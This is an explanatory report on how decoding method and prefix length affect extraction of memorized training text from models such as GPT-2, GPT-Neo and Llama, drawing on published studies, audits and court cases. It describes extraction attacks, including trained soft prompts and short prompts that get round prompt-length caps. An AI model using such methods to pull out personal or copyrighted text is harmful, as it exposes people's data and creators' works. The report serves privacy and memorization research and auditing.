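# How Sampling Method and Prefix Length Affect the Extraction of Memorized Training Text from Language Models

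## What is memorized text, and how does a model choose what to write?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Its developers train it on a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. Most of its output is newly worded, but it occasionally reproduces a passage from its training data word for word, such as a software licence, a news story or someone's phone number. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that this happens more often with larger models and with passages that occur many times in the training data. It also depends on two things that the person running the model controls. These are the decoding method, which is the rule that turns the model's predictions into words, and the prefix, which is the part of the original passage included in the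 prompt.

### Tokens and their probabilities

Models read and write in tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. At each step, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

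The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these single steps:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.005, or roughly one in 200. At 0.99 per token, it is about 0.6. A modest change in each token's probability, whether from a different decoding method or a longer prompt, can therefore determine whether a long passage appears intact.

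Training raises these probabilities. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that a model with a perfect score on its training objective would have memorized which token follows every prefix in the training set. Real models fall far short of this because their training sets are too large and they train on most of the text only a few times.

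Training usually happens in stages. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict text in a large general corpus. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on about 40 GB of web pages. In fine-tuning, developers or their customers train the model further on a smaller corpus, such as patents or medical papers, or for a particular task, such as summarizing. Fine-tuning may erase some of the text the model memorized earlier, and may also cause it to memorize new text. In *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) still listed as an open question whether the known patterns of memorization hold for models fine-tuned on a special domain.

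### From probabilities to words

Take the unfinished sentence "She locked the door and put the key in her". Suppose that a model gives probability to only five next tokens: "pocket" 0.40, "bag" 0.24, "purse" 0.16, "coat" 0.12 and "shoe" 0.08. (These are made-up numbers, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.)

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "pocket", so the same prompt gives the same output every time. In the notation of *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), that output has a probability of 1 and every other continuation has a probability of 0.

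Choosing the most probable token at each step does not guarantee the most probable sequence. Suppose the most probable next token is "and" after "pocket", at 0.30, and "beside" after "bag", at 0.90. Then "pocket and" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, and "bag beside" has 0.24 × 0.90 = 0.216. Beam search partly solves this problem. It keeps a fixed number of candidate continuations, extends each of them at every step, and retains the ones with the highest overall probability, as *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) describes. With two beams, the search keeps both "pocket" and "bag" at the first step and finds "bag beside" at the second. If the training text read "put the key in her bag beside the passport", greedy decoding would miss it, but beam search would still have a candidate that matches it after these two steps. Beam search can also miss the most probable continuation, because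 checking every possible one is infeasible for long texts.

Greedy decoding and beam search are deterministic, while the other common methods draw the next token at random. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) divides them the same way. The simplest random method is untruncated sampling, which draws from the distribution exactly as the model computed it, so "bag" comes up 24 times in 100.

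Temperature reshapes the distribution before the draw. A model first computes a raw score $u_i$, or logit, for each token, and a standard function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing every score by a temperature $t$ changes the result:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

At $t=1$ the distribution is unchanged. At $t=0.5$ it sharpens, and "pocket" rises from 40% to 61%. At $t=2$ it flattens, and "pocket" drops to 29% while "shoe" rises from 8% to 13%. As $t$ approaches zero, the method becomes greedy decoding. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (Lee, Le and colleagues, 2023) uses "temperature" as its label for sampling at $t=1$, which is untruncated sampling.

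Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With $k=2$, it keeps "pocket" and "bag", at 62.5% and 37.5%. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p=0.75$, the first two tokens reach only 0.64, so top-p also keeps "purse". The three probabilities add up to 0.80 and are rescaled to 50%, 30% and 20%. The number of tokens top-p keeps depends on the shape of the distribution. If the model had given "pocket" a probability of 0.97, top-p would have kept only that token, while top-k with $k=2$ would still have kept two.

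| Next token | Untruncated ($t=1$) | Greedy | $t=0.5$ | $t=2$ | Top-k ($k=2$) | Top-p ($p=0.75$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pocket | 40% | 100% | 61% | 29% | 62.5% | 50% |
| bag | 24% | 0 | 22% | 23% | 37.5% | 30% |
| purse | 16% | 0 | 10% | 19% | 0 | 20% |
| coat | 12% | 0 | 5% | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| shoe | 8% | 0 | 2% | 13% | 0 | 0 |

(Beam search has no column, since it compares whole sequences.)

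Cutting off the tail of the distribution was meant to improve the quality of the writing. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They showed that GPT-2 fell into loops under beam search, endlessly repeating the name of a Mexican university, and drifted into nonsense under untruncated sampling. They traced the nonsense to the tail, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are sampled too often.

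Truncation can make memorized text either more or less likely to be generated. It raises the probability of every token it keeps, and these gains multiply over a 50-token passage. But if it removes the passage's next token at any step, the model cannot produce the passage. If a training text continued with "purse", that token would have a 16% chance at this step under untruncated sampling, 20% under the top-p setting in the table, and 0% under top-k with $k=2$. Arithmetic alone doesn't show which effect is larger for real passages.

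### Memorization, extraction and the standard test

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) treats memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A model has memorized a training passage if it assigns that passage a probability too high for general predictability to explain. Extraction means prompting the model to output a memorized passage. A passage must be memorized before it can be extracted, but it can be present in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without any known prompt reliably producing it. A failed extraction attempt therefore does not prove that the model did not memorize the passage.

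A successful match does not always prove memorization either. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will usually do so, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues tested this on the chat model OLMo 2 32B Instruct with 3,000 sequences from its training data and 3,000 that were not, and the model reproduced both at equal rates.

The usual test splits a training passage in two. The first part, the prefix, goes into the prompt. The second part, the suffix, stays hidden, and the researcher compares it with what the model writes. Definition 3.1 of Carlini and colleagues, from 2022, makes this exact. Take a model $f$ and a piece of text $s$. Under the definition, $s$ counts as extractable with $k$ tokens of context when two conditions hold for some $k$-token prefix $p$:

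- the training data of $f$ contains $p$ followed directly by $s$;
- $f$ outputs $s$ when it receives $p$ as its prompt and decodes greedily.

They give the example of a training set that includes "My phone number is 555-6789". If the prompt "My phone number is" makes "555-6789" the model's most likely output, the number is extractable with four words of context.

Later authors call this test discoverable extraction. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) explain in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* that many researchers now reserve "extractable" for text that an outsider could obtain without having the training data, so the new name avoids confusion. Someone running the discoverable test has the data and can feed the model the exact words that preceded the target. Definition 3.1 requires greedy decoding. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in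 language models via probabilistic extraction*, state the test more generally, letting the researcher choose the decoding method.

The suffix must be long enough to make a coincidental match implausible, and is usually 50 tokens. Carlini and colleagues report that 50 tokens correspond to 25 words on average in the GPT-Neo models' training data, while Cooper gives about 37 words as a general equivalent. The source code in the GPT-Neo data probably explains some of the difference, since code tends to have more tokens per word than prose. Prefix length varies more between studies, but 50 tokens is common there too.

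### Why reproduced text matters

Some of the memorized text that models reproduce is personal. Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) gives the example of a prompt beginning "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg...", which GPT-2 continued with a real person's full name, phone number, email address and postal address. Reproducing such information can do harm even when it isn't secret. For example, someone who posts an address as the contact for a software project has not agreed to have it appear in an unrelated conversation.

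The other concern is copyright, where the distinction between memorization and extraction has come before the courts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German collecting society, against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), the court held that the lyrics memorized in the model and the lyrics delivered to users were both legally reproductions. On this view, a model can infringe copyright even before anyone extracts text from it. The law firm Hogan Lovells' page *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court. The Munich court has since taken the same view of the music generator Suno, as The Freelance reported in *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). In a 2025 case about the image generator Stable Diffusion,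 however, an English judge found that the model's weights store no copies of the works, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

### The attack on GPT-2

A 2020 study by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2021, overturned the assumption that large models leak very little of their training data. Many researchers had believed this because the models predicted unseen text almost as well as text from the training set. The team had the largest GPT-2 model write 600,000 texts of 256 tokens each, in three equal batches. For the first batch they used top-k sampling with $k=40$ and an empty prompt. For the second they lowered the temperature from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens, to get more varied openings. For the third they used top-k sampling again, with 5 to 10 tokens of web text as a prompt. They then ranked the texts by six measures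 of suspiciously high probability. The most productive measure compared GPT-2's predictions with how far zlib, a file compressor, could shrink the same text.

They picked 1,800 candidates from the top of these rankings, searched for them online, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They found 604 distinct memorized examples, including news stories, licences, contact details of private individuals, and a random identifier that occurred in only one training document. This is a very small yield from a 40 GB corpus, but the team had examined only 1,800 of its 600,000 texts and had mostly prompted the model with little or nothing. They wrote that their work "vastly" underestimated what GPT-2 had memorized.

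The team also had direct evidence that a better prompt or decoding method would extract more memorized text. Given "3.14159" and greedy decoding, GPT-2 produced the first 25 digits of pi correctly. A method similar to beam search raised this to 500 digits, and greedy decoding with the slightly fuller prompt "pi is 3.14159" produced 799. The team also could not reliably reproduce any of its 273 memorized web-text examples from the short prompts that had first produced them, but the model generated nearly all of them with high probability when the prompt contained everything that preceded them in the text. These results came from one number string and one batch of examples, so they could not show how the amount extracted grows with prompt length or how the sampling methods compare.

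### Which study varied what

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues studied how the prompt affects extraction. They took sequences of up to 500 tokens from the training data, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens as a prefix, and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly. Models reproduced more text when given longer prefixes. Their only comparison of decoding methods was a side experiment that tested greedy decoding against beam search with 100 beams. They deliberately left out random sampling because it tends to produce novel wording and they wanted to find as much memorized text as possible.

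In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared untruncated, top-k and top-p sampling in GPT-2 and found more overlap with the training text under top-k and top-p. They started every text from the same prompt, an end-of-document marker with no training passage, so the study provides no evidence about prefix length. They also did not test greedy decoding or beam search.

The two teams also counted different things. The 2022 percentages are shares of training passages that the model completed correctly, while the 2023 percentages are shares of generated documents that contain copied, reworded or condensed training text. A higher percentage in one study therefore does not mean that its method extracts more. The models in both studies date from 2019 to 2022.

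The citations include two researchers named Lee, who are easy to confuse. Jooyoung Lee led the sampling study. Katherine Lee, then at Google, co-authored both the GPT-2 attack and the 2022 prefix study, and her group wrote *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), which is about removing repeated passages from training data.

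## Does a longer prefix draw out more training text?

In the 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues, the largest model correctly completed 33% of the test passages when given the 50 tokens before the suffix, and 65% when given the 450 tokens before it. Later studies of other models also found that longer prefixes drew out more training text. The two percentages are easy to misread because the team deliberately filled the sample with repeated text.

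### How the experiment worked

The main experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, an 825 GB collection of books, web pages, source code and other text. Because the Pile was public, the researchers could take any passage from it and compare a model's continuation with the original text.

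The 6B model produced about one 100-token text per second on a single graphics processor, so testing the whole collection would have taken more than 30 years of processor time. A random sample of 50,000 passages would have been feasible, but it would have included very few of the passages that occur hundreds of times in the Pile, and earlier work had found that models memorize those best.

The team therefore grouped passages of each length (50, 100, 150 and so on up to 500 tokens) into narrow bands by how often each passage occurred in the Pile, and drew 1,000 passages from each band. Band $n$ ran from $2^{n/4}$ to $2^{(n+1)/4}$ occurrences, so one band, for example, held passages that occurred 724 to 861 times. This gave roughly 50,000 passages at each length and 500,000 in all.

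The last 50 tokens of each passage served as the suffix, and greedy decoding had to reproduce all 50. One prompt, from a page of quotations, ended with "A new idea is first". The 2.7B model matched the next eight words but then wrote "before" where the page has "until", so it failed. The 6B model completed the passage. Because a single wrong token fails the whole passage, a little extra context can turn a failure into a success by correcting that token.

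### What "log-linear" means here

Carlini and colleagues describe the rise from 33% to 65% as log-linear: the share of extractable passages goes up by about the same number of percentage points each time the prefix doubles. They give no figure per doubling, but the endpoints imply one. Going from 50 to 450 tokens multiplies the prefix by nine, which is $\log_2 9\approx 3.17$ doublings. Dividing the 32-point gain by 3.17 gives about 10 points per doubling, so for a prefix of $k$ tokens the share is roughly

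$$E(k)\approx 33+10\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{k}{50}\right)\ \text{percent.}$$

Interpolating along this line gives 43% at 100 tokens, 53% at 200 and 63% at 400. Each extra token adds less than the one before. Lengthening the prefix from 50 to 100 tokens adds about 10 points, while going from 400 to 450 adds less than 2. The line must also flatten eventually, since it would otherwise reach 100% at around 5,000 tokens.

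The share of extractable passages only about doubles between the shortest and longest prefixes reported, although the paper's introduction describes extraction with longer context as "orders of magnitude easier". The doubling is still a large effect compared with that of model size. Averaged over all prefix lengths, a model with ten times as many parameters completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.

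A longer prefix may help partly because it is less ambiguous. Two training passages can begin with the same words and then diverge, and the test accepts only the suffix of the passage being tested. When the team searched the entire Pile for the model's outputs, they found many that continued the same prompt elsewhere in the data. For passages with 100 repetitions, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data. A longer prefix fits fewer passages, so it should turn some of these misses into matches. However, the team compared results by repetition count, which does not show how much of the prefix effect comes from reduced ambiguity.

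### Why 65% is not a share of the training data

Passages that occur hundreds of times are rare in the Pile, but the main sample gives them the same weight as passages that occur a handful of times. Although this weighting suits the team's purpose of comparing conditions, it means that the averages of 33% and 65% greatly overstate how much of an ordinary page the model could reproduce.

For a more representative figure, the team also drew 100,000 passages uniformly at random, in lengths of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 tokens. Longer prefixes helped here too. With 950 tokens of context, the 6B model completed 7% of the 1,000-token passages, about a ninth of its rate in the main sample, even though the prefix was more than twice as long. The 125M model completed 4%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, which was not trained on the Pile, completed 2%. From this sample, the team estimated that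 at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the 6B model but not from GPT-2 XL.

| Sample | Model | Prefix | Passages completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted towards repeated text | GPT-Neo 6B | 50 tokens | 33% |
| Weighted towards repeated text | GPT-Neo 6B | 450 tokens | 65% |
| Uniform | GPT-Neo 6B | 950 tokens | 7% |
| Uniform | GPT-Neo 125M | 950 tokens | 4% |
| Uniform | GPT-2 XL | 950 tokens | 2% |

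### The GPT-2 baseline

The study included GPT-2 to estimate how many suffixes a model could get right without having memorized them. Because GPT-2 was trained on different web text, its successes should mostly reflect general prediction skill. On the weighted sample, it completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages it completed were mainly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones, whereas larger GPT-Neo models did much better.

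*Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues, 2023) found an even wider gap on a public benchmark of 15,000 Pile passages. With 50-token prefixes, GPT-Neo 1.3B completed 45% and the largest GPT-2 completed 1.9%.

These comparisons show that GPT-Neo's score is not mostly good guessing. They are less conclusive about why the score rises with prefix length, because a longer prefix also helps a model that has never seen the passage. On the uniform sample, GPT-2 XL was nearly twice as accurate with 950 tokens of context as with 50. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A web page displays error notices for lines 600 and 602 of a program, and the suffix begins with the notice for line 604, most of which anyone could write after seeing the first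 two.

GPT-2 XL improved by only about one percentage point in absolute terms. If its score also doubled on the weighted sample, where it averaged 6%, predictability would explain a few points of the 32-point rise and memorization would explain most of it. Measuring predictability's contribution properly requires comparable unseen text at every prefix length, which the later section on predictable text discusses.

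### Different passages at different lengths

A weakness of the main experiment is that the short and long prefixes came from different texts. The 50-token prefixes came from 100-token passages, and the 450-token prefixes came from 500-token passages. A 500-token passage that recurs word for word a hundred times may well be an unusual kind of text, such as a full software licence. If long repeated passages are easier to memorize, an effect of the passages would look like an effect of prefix length.

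Carlini and colleagues tested for this in an appendix. They took passages of several lengths, all repeated the same number of times, and prompted the 6B model with the first 50 tokens, then with longer openings, up to 50 tokens short of the end. Each time they checked the next 50 tokens. At any given prompt length, the results for short and long passages were nearly the same. A 50-token prompt worked about as well whether it came from a 100-token passage or a 500-token one, so long passages are not inherently easier to extract. The overlap also implies that extraction rises with prompt length within a single set of passages, because the 500-token passages start at about the same rate as the 100-token ones and reach a higher rate with 450 tokens of context.

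However, the control did not test short and long prefixes on the same target, because the 50 tokens under test moved further into the passage as the prompt grew. With a 50-token prompt, the target was tokens 51 to 100, and with a 450-token prompt, it was tokens 451 to 500. If later parts of a repeated passage are easier to continue for some reason other than prefix length, the control would not detect it.

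A later study of books comes closer to keeping the target text fixed. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) slid a window through four complete books, ten characters at a time, and repeated this with prefixes of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens. The suffix was always 50 tokens, so every stretch of text except near the beginning of a book served as a target at every prefix length. They counted a suffix as extracted if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it under top-k sampling with $k=40$, then measured how much of each book these suffixes covered.

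Longer prefixes generally extracted more of the books from all three models tested (Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B). With a 2025 novel that Llama 3.1 70B could not have trained on, no prefix length extracted anything except the copyright notice, so the increase was not just a product of long prompts.

### Whether other models behave the same way

The 2022 paper includes replications on three other groups of models, and it introduces them as a repeat of the analysis of model size, duplication and context length. None of the three reports results for different context lengths:

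- T5 is a family of Google models that fill in blanks, so its test had no prefix or suffix. The team removed 15% of a passage's tokens at random and checked whether the model restored them all. They reported results by model size and repetition count.
- Three 1.5-billion-parameter models, which Katherine Lee's group had trained on original and deduplicated versions of the web collection C4, served to test the effect of repetition.
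- Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, always received a 100-token prompt. The 66B model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo did. OPT's developers had deduplicated its training data and removed parts of the Pile, and the team could not tell whether this careful preparation or the change in data explained the difference.

In 2022, the evidence about prefix length came from one model family and one training set. The OPT result is a reason to doubt that the percentages apply to other models, even where longer prefixes extract more training text.

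Kiyomaru et al. (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, also found more memorization with longer prompts, though they warn that the standard test gives false positives, particularly for infrequent texts. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same trend for Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was also trained on the Pile, so this result covers new models but not new data. *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting* (2024) adds evidence from StarCoderBase, a model for writing computer code.

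The shape of the curve is less settled for prefixes under 50 tokens. Ozdayi and colleagues kept the suffix at 50 tokens, varied the prefix, and found that extraction rose roughly logarithmically with prefix length in GPT-Neo 125M and 1.3B. *Ethicist* (2023), an extraction-method paper, reports an approximately linear rise from 10 to 50 tokens on a benchmark of Pile passages, which would mean that each added token helps about equally. The two results may not differ much, since a gentle curve can look straight over so short a range.

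Satvaty and colleagues provide the most recent test, from October 2026. They drew about 49,400 web passages uniformly at random from the Pile and gave three newer models prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. The suffix was 32 tokens, and it counted as exposed if the model gave it a probability above about one in nine million. That is a very lenient threshold, but few passages met it:

| Model | 32-token prefix | 64-token prefix | 128-token prefix | Gain from 32 to 64 | Gain from 64 to 128 |
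|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 116 | 384 | 659 | 268 | 275 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 87 | 325 | 582 | 238 | 257 |
| Falcon 7B | 44 | 285 | 571 | 241 | 286 |

The last two columns are differences between the published counts. In each model the two doublings added similar numbers of passages, which is close to the log-linear pattern reported in 2022. But the highest count, 659, is only 1.3% of the sample, and one doubling adds about half a percentage point, compared with 10 points in the weighted GPT-Neo sample. Some of the passages may have been missing from these models' training data, which would lower the counts. The printed examples appear to start at the top of a web page whatever the prefix length, so a longer prefix probably moved the target further down the page here as well.

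The same study shows that the additional text has to come from the original passage. Satvaty and colleagues placed either an unrelated document or a closely related one in front of each prefix. With a 64-token prefix, Llama 3 8B had 384 exposed passages without a document, 384 with an unrelated one and 387 with a related one. With a 32-token prefix, adding a document reduced the count from 116 to 106 for one type of document and 95 for the other. Extending the true prefix from 32 to 64 tokens, by comparison, more than tripled the count.

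*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) surveys the research on both prefix length and sampling, and credits the two findings correctly. It cites Katherine Lee's group ("Lee et al. 2022") and the conference version of the 2022 prefix study ("Carlini et al. 2023") for the prefix effect, and Jooyoung Lee's group ("Lee et al. 2023") for the effect of top-k and top-p sampling. Someone who shortened both Lee citations to "Lee et al." could easily attribute both findings to the same paper.

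### The discoverability phenomenon

The model's weights are the same whether the prompt has 50 tokens or 450, so a passage that appears only with the longer prompt must already have been memorized when the shorter one failed. Carlini and colleagues call this the discoverability phenomenon, meaning that some memorization becomes apparent only under certain conditions, such as when the prompt is long enough. A test with one prefix length therefore gives a lower bound on how much the model has memorized.

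In the book experiments, Cooper and colleagues found that the gains from longer prefixes diminished as prefixes grew, which fits the log-linear pattern. But some text could not be extracted at any length they tried. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, yet it had persistent gaps, including one from roughly the 75,000th to the 120,000th character. Very little of Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her* was extractable even with 800 tokens of context. The simplest explanation is that the model had not memorized those parts, although no experiment can try every possible prompt.

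### Would a limit on prompt length help?

Based on this result, Carlini and colleagues suggested that companies could limit the length of prompts that customers send to a model. They said this would "significantly reduce extraction risk" until someone developed stronger attacks. An attacker who needs the exact 100 tokens before a secret will usually not have them. They also cited a report that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, rarely produced memorized code in ordinary use, and did so mostly when given long excerpts that closely resembled its training data.

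Their own figures suggest that a limit would have to be very tight. A 50-token cap would still have left a third of the weighted sample extractable, and it is far too short for a user who wants a document summarized or a program corrected. On the fitted line, a 400-token cap would have reduced extraction very little compared with 450 tokens.

A cap on prompt length also limits only what the user types. The model's own output also serves as context, so if a short prompt produces the right opening, the model can generate the rest of a long prefix itself. Cooper and colleagues used the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to get Llama 3.1 70B to produce nearly all of the book, almost word for word. This is an extreme case because the model had memorized essentially the whole text, and most of the books in the study would not be reproduced this way. But a prompt limit gives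 the least protection to the text that a model has memorized most thoroughly.

Ozdayi and colleagues strengthened the attack by training a soft prompt, a set of numerical inputs placed before the prefix, to make the model continue with training text. With 50-token prefixes, it raised the extraction rate for GPT-Neo 1.3B from 45% to 54.3%, and it helped more when the prefix was shorter. Training the soft prompt requires access to the model's weights, so this attack threatens openly released models more than a service that accepts only text. A carefully placed short prefix can sometimes outperform a long one, as a later section explains.

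A service can also use the same technique as a defence, without limiting what users type. Adding a soft prompt trained to discourage memorized text cut extraction from GPT-Neo 1.3B from 45% to 1%, but it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16.9%. Ozdayi and colleagues tested this defence only against ordinary prefixes and greedy decoding, not against their own attack.

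### What auditors need

Discoverability is a problem for anyone checking a model for private or copyrighted text. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a correct audit would probably have to prompt the model with its training data, because no known method could find the less accessible memorized passages without a long stretch of the original context. A developer can do this, but an outside auditor can do it only if the training data is public or the auditor already has a copy of the work in question.

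Prefix length therefore affects an audit's results, including how large the difference between models appears. In the counts from Satvaty and colleagues, Llama 3 8B exposed 2.6 times as many passages as Falcon 7B with 32-token prefixes, but only 1.15 times as many with 128-token prefixes.

Someone who fails to extract a book from a model cannot conclude that the developer left it out of the training data. Cooper and colleagues note that most passages from Books3, a collection of pirated books in Llama's training data, were not extractable even from Llama 3.1 70B.

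AIhub's *Rethinking LLM Memorization* (2024) describes a test that searches for the shortest prompt of any kind that makes the model produce a target text exactly. The auditor needs the target text, but not the text that preceded it in the training data. The test measures prompt length instead of setting it in advance.

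## Which decoding method draws out the most training text in a single attempt?

When a model gets one attempt to complete a training passage, the deterministic methods probably recover the most text, with beam search slightly ahead of greedy decoding. Top-k and top-p sampling come next, and untruncated sampling recovers the least. Neither of the two main studies tested this whole ranking, since Carlini and colleagues compared only the deterministic methods and Lee and colleagues only the random ones. Combining their results requires some arithmetic and a careful check of each team's baseline.

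### Greedy decoding against beam search

Carlini and colleagues reran part of their GPT-Neo experiment with beam search, keeping 100 candidate continuations at each step. Beam search extracted just under 2 percentage points more of the passages than greedy decoding on average, and 5.6 points more at most. This gain is small given that the model has to run on about 100 candidates at every step, and it suggests that the large gain on the digits of pi in the 2020 attack was unusual.

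The two methods produced the same output only 45% of the time, but their success rates were very close. Most of the differences therefore gave beam search no net gain, either because both outputs were wrong or because the passages it gained roughly balanced the ones it lost.

As in the earlier "bag beside" example, beam search can recover a passage whose true token ranks second at some step, if the text after that token is probable enough to outweigh the rival's lead. This requires a passage that the model has memorized well except for one weak spot. Greedy decoding already succeeds when every true token ranks first. If the passage is poorly memorized, the later true tokens are not probable enough to make up the difference. They also fall short if the rival begins another memorized text, because its continuation is just as probable. The small average gain suggests that few passages in the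 sample fit this description.

Carlini and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the choice of decoding method did not significantly affect their results. That conclusion is reasonable for greedy decoding and beam search, but not for random sampling, which they left out because it tends to produce novel wording. They support that reason with a study, published as McCoy (2023), that measured how much of several models' output was new, using 12 generation methods and all four sizes of GPT-2.

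### How the sampling comparison worked

Lee and colleagues took up the methods that the prefix study had omitted. They used GPT-2 in all four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (called small, medium, large and XL). For each size they analysed 10,000 texts from each of three sampling methods, or 120,000 texts in all:

- untruncated sampling, at a temperature of 1;
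- top-k sampling, with $k=40$;
- top-p sampling, with $p$ between 0.8 and 1.

The team took these texts from a collection of GPT-2's output that OpenAI had published for other researchers to study, with 250,000 training examples for each model. The collection's owners told the team which settings had produced the texts. The prompt was only an end-of-text marker, so the model could repeat a training passage only if the text it was generating happened to lead into one.

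The top-p setting covers a range of values. At $p=0.8$, the method can discard up to a fifth of the probability at each step, but close to 1 it discards almost nothing, so some of the top-p texts may differ little from texts sampled without truncation. Lee and colleagues do not break down their results by $p$.

Greedy decoding could not have been a fourth condition in this design. It is deterministic, so 10,000 runs from the end-of-text marker would have produced the same text every time. Beam search has the same limitation. Comparing greedy decoding with sampling requires many different prompts, such as the training prefixes that Carlini and colleagues used.

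### How the detector finds reused text

Without a prefix, there is no particular suffix to check the output against, and a copied sentence could come from any of about eight million web pages. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training data, so the team searched OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of it. They could not detect copying from any page missing from OpenWebText.

In the first of the search's two main steps, a search engine compares the words in a generated text with those in every OpenWebText document and returns the ten closest documents. To see whether ten was enough, the team tried other limits on untruncated texts from GPT-2 XL. The search detected reuse in 1.46% of the texts with a limit of five documents and 1.54% with a limit of 30, so the limit made little difference.

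Second, an alignment program, improved from the one that won a 2014 plagiarism-detection contest, looks for the overlapping passages. It splits both documents into sentences, scores each pair of sentences by the distinctive words they share, joins neighbouring matches into longer passages, and discards short or overlapping ones. It also sorts the matches into three types: verbatim reuse (exact copying), paraphrase (rewording), and idea reuse (condensing or expanding another passage's content).

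When Lee and colleagues checked 200 of the program's results by hand, only 51% of the supposed paraphrases were correct. Some differed from the source by only one character, and others had a different date or number. The team therefore added two checks. A language model trained to recognize paraphrases had to score at least one pair of sentences between 0.5 and 0.99, where the upper limit excludes near-identical copies. The two sentences also had to mention exactly the same named entities, such as people, places and dates.

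The detector counts a match as verbatim only if the two passages share an unbroken string of at least 256 characters, and both passages in any match must be at least 150 characters long. By comparison, the 50-token suffix in the prefix study averages 127 characters. Lee and colleagues also excluded sentences that the model had put in quotation marks.

They measured the detector's precision (the share of its findings that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds) on two labelled datasets. The table also includes the precision they found by hand after adding the new checks.

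| Test | Measure | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanDataset | Precision | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PanDataset | Recall | 0.986 | 0.723 | 0.412 |
| GptPlagiarismDataset | Precision | 0.96 | 0.846 | 0.99 |
| GptPlagiarismDataset | Recall | 0.87 | 0.785 | 0.30 |
| Results checked by hand | Precision | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

The detector does well on verbatim reuse in every test but much worse on idea reuse. It misses between 59% and 70% of real idea cases on the labelled datasets, and more than a third of its idea findings in the hand check were wrong. Its idea precision of 0.99 on GptPlagiarismDataset shows that it rarely confuses idea reuse with the other two kinds. But every pair of documents in that dataset contains some kind of reuse, so the figure doesn't measure how often the detector reports idea reuse in pairs with no reuse.

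Idea matches can be loose. In one printed example, GPT-2 wrote rules for an invented game card named Horrible Combustion, including what happens when something deals it lethal damage. The detector matched this to a real ruling about a creature that takes lethal damage. The passages share a subject and a style, but it is hard to say that either condenses the other.

Lee and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds because the detector misses many real cases and ignores short ones. This is reasonable for verbatim reuse, but false positives inflate the counts for idea reuse, and they seem to be common, judging by the hand check.

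### What the team found in GPT-2

Top-k and top-p sampling produced more reuse than untruncated sampling at all four model sizes. The paper plots these results as percentages and gives exact counts for only one pre-trained model. The counts below are numbers of texts out of 10,000.

| Kind of reuse | Untruncated | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 47 | 65 | 70 |
| Paraphrase | 16 | 32 | 32 |
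| Idea | 5 | 38 | 15 |

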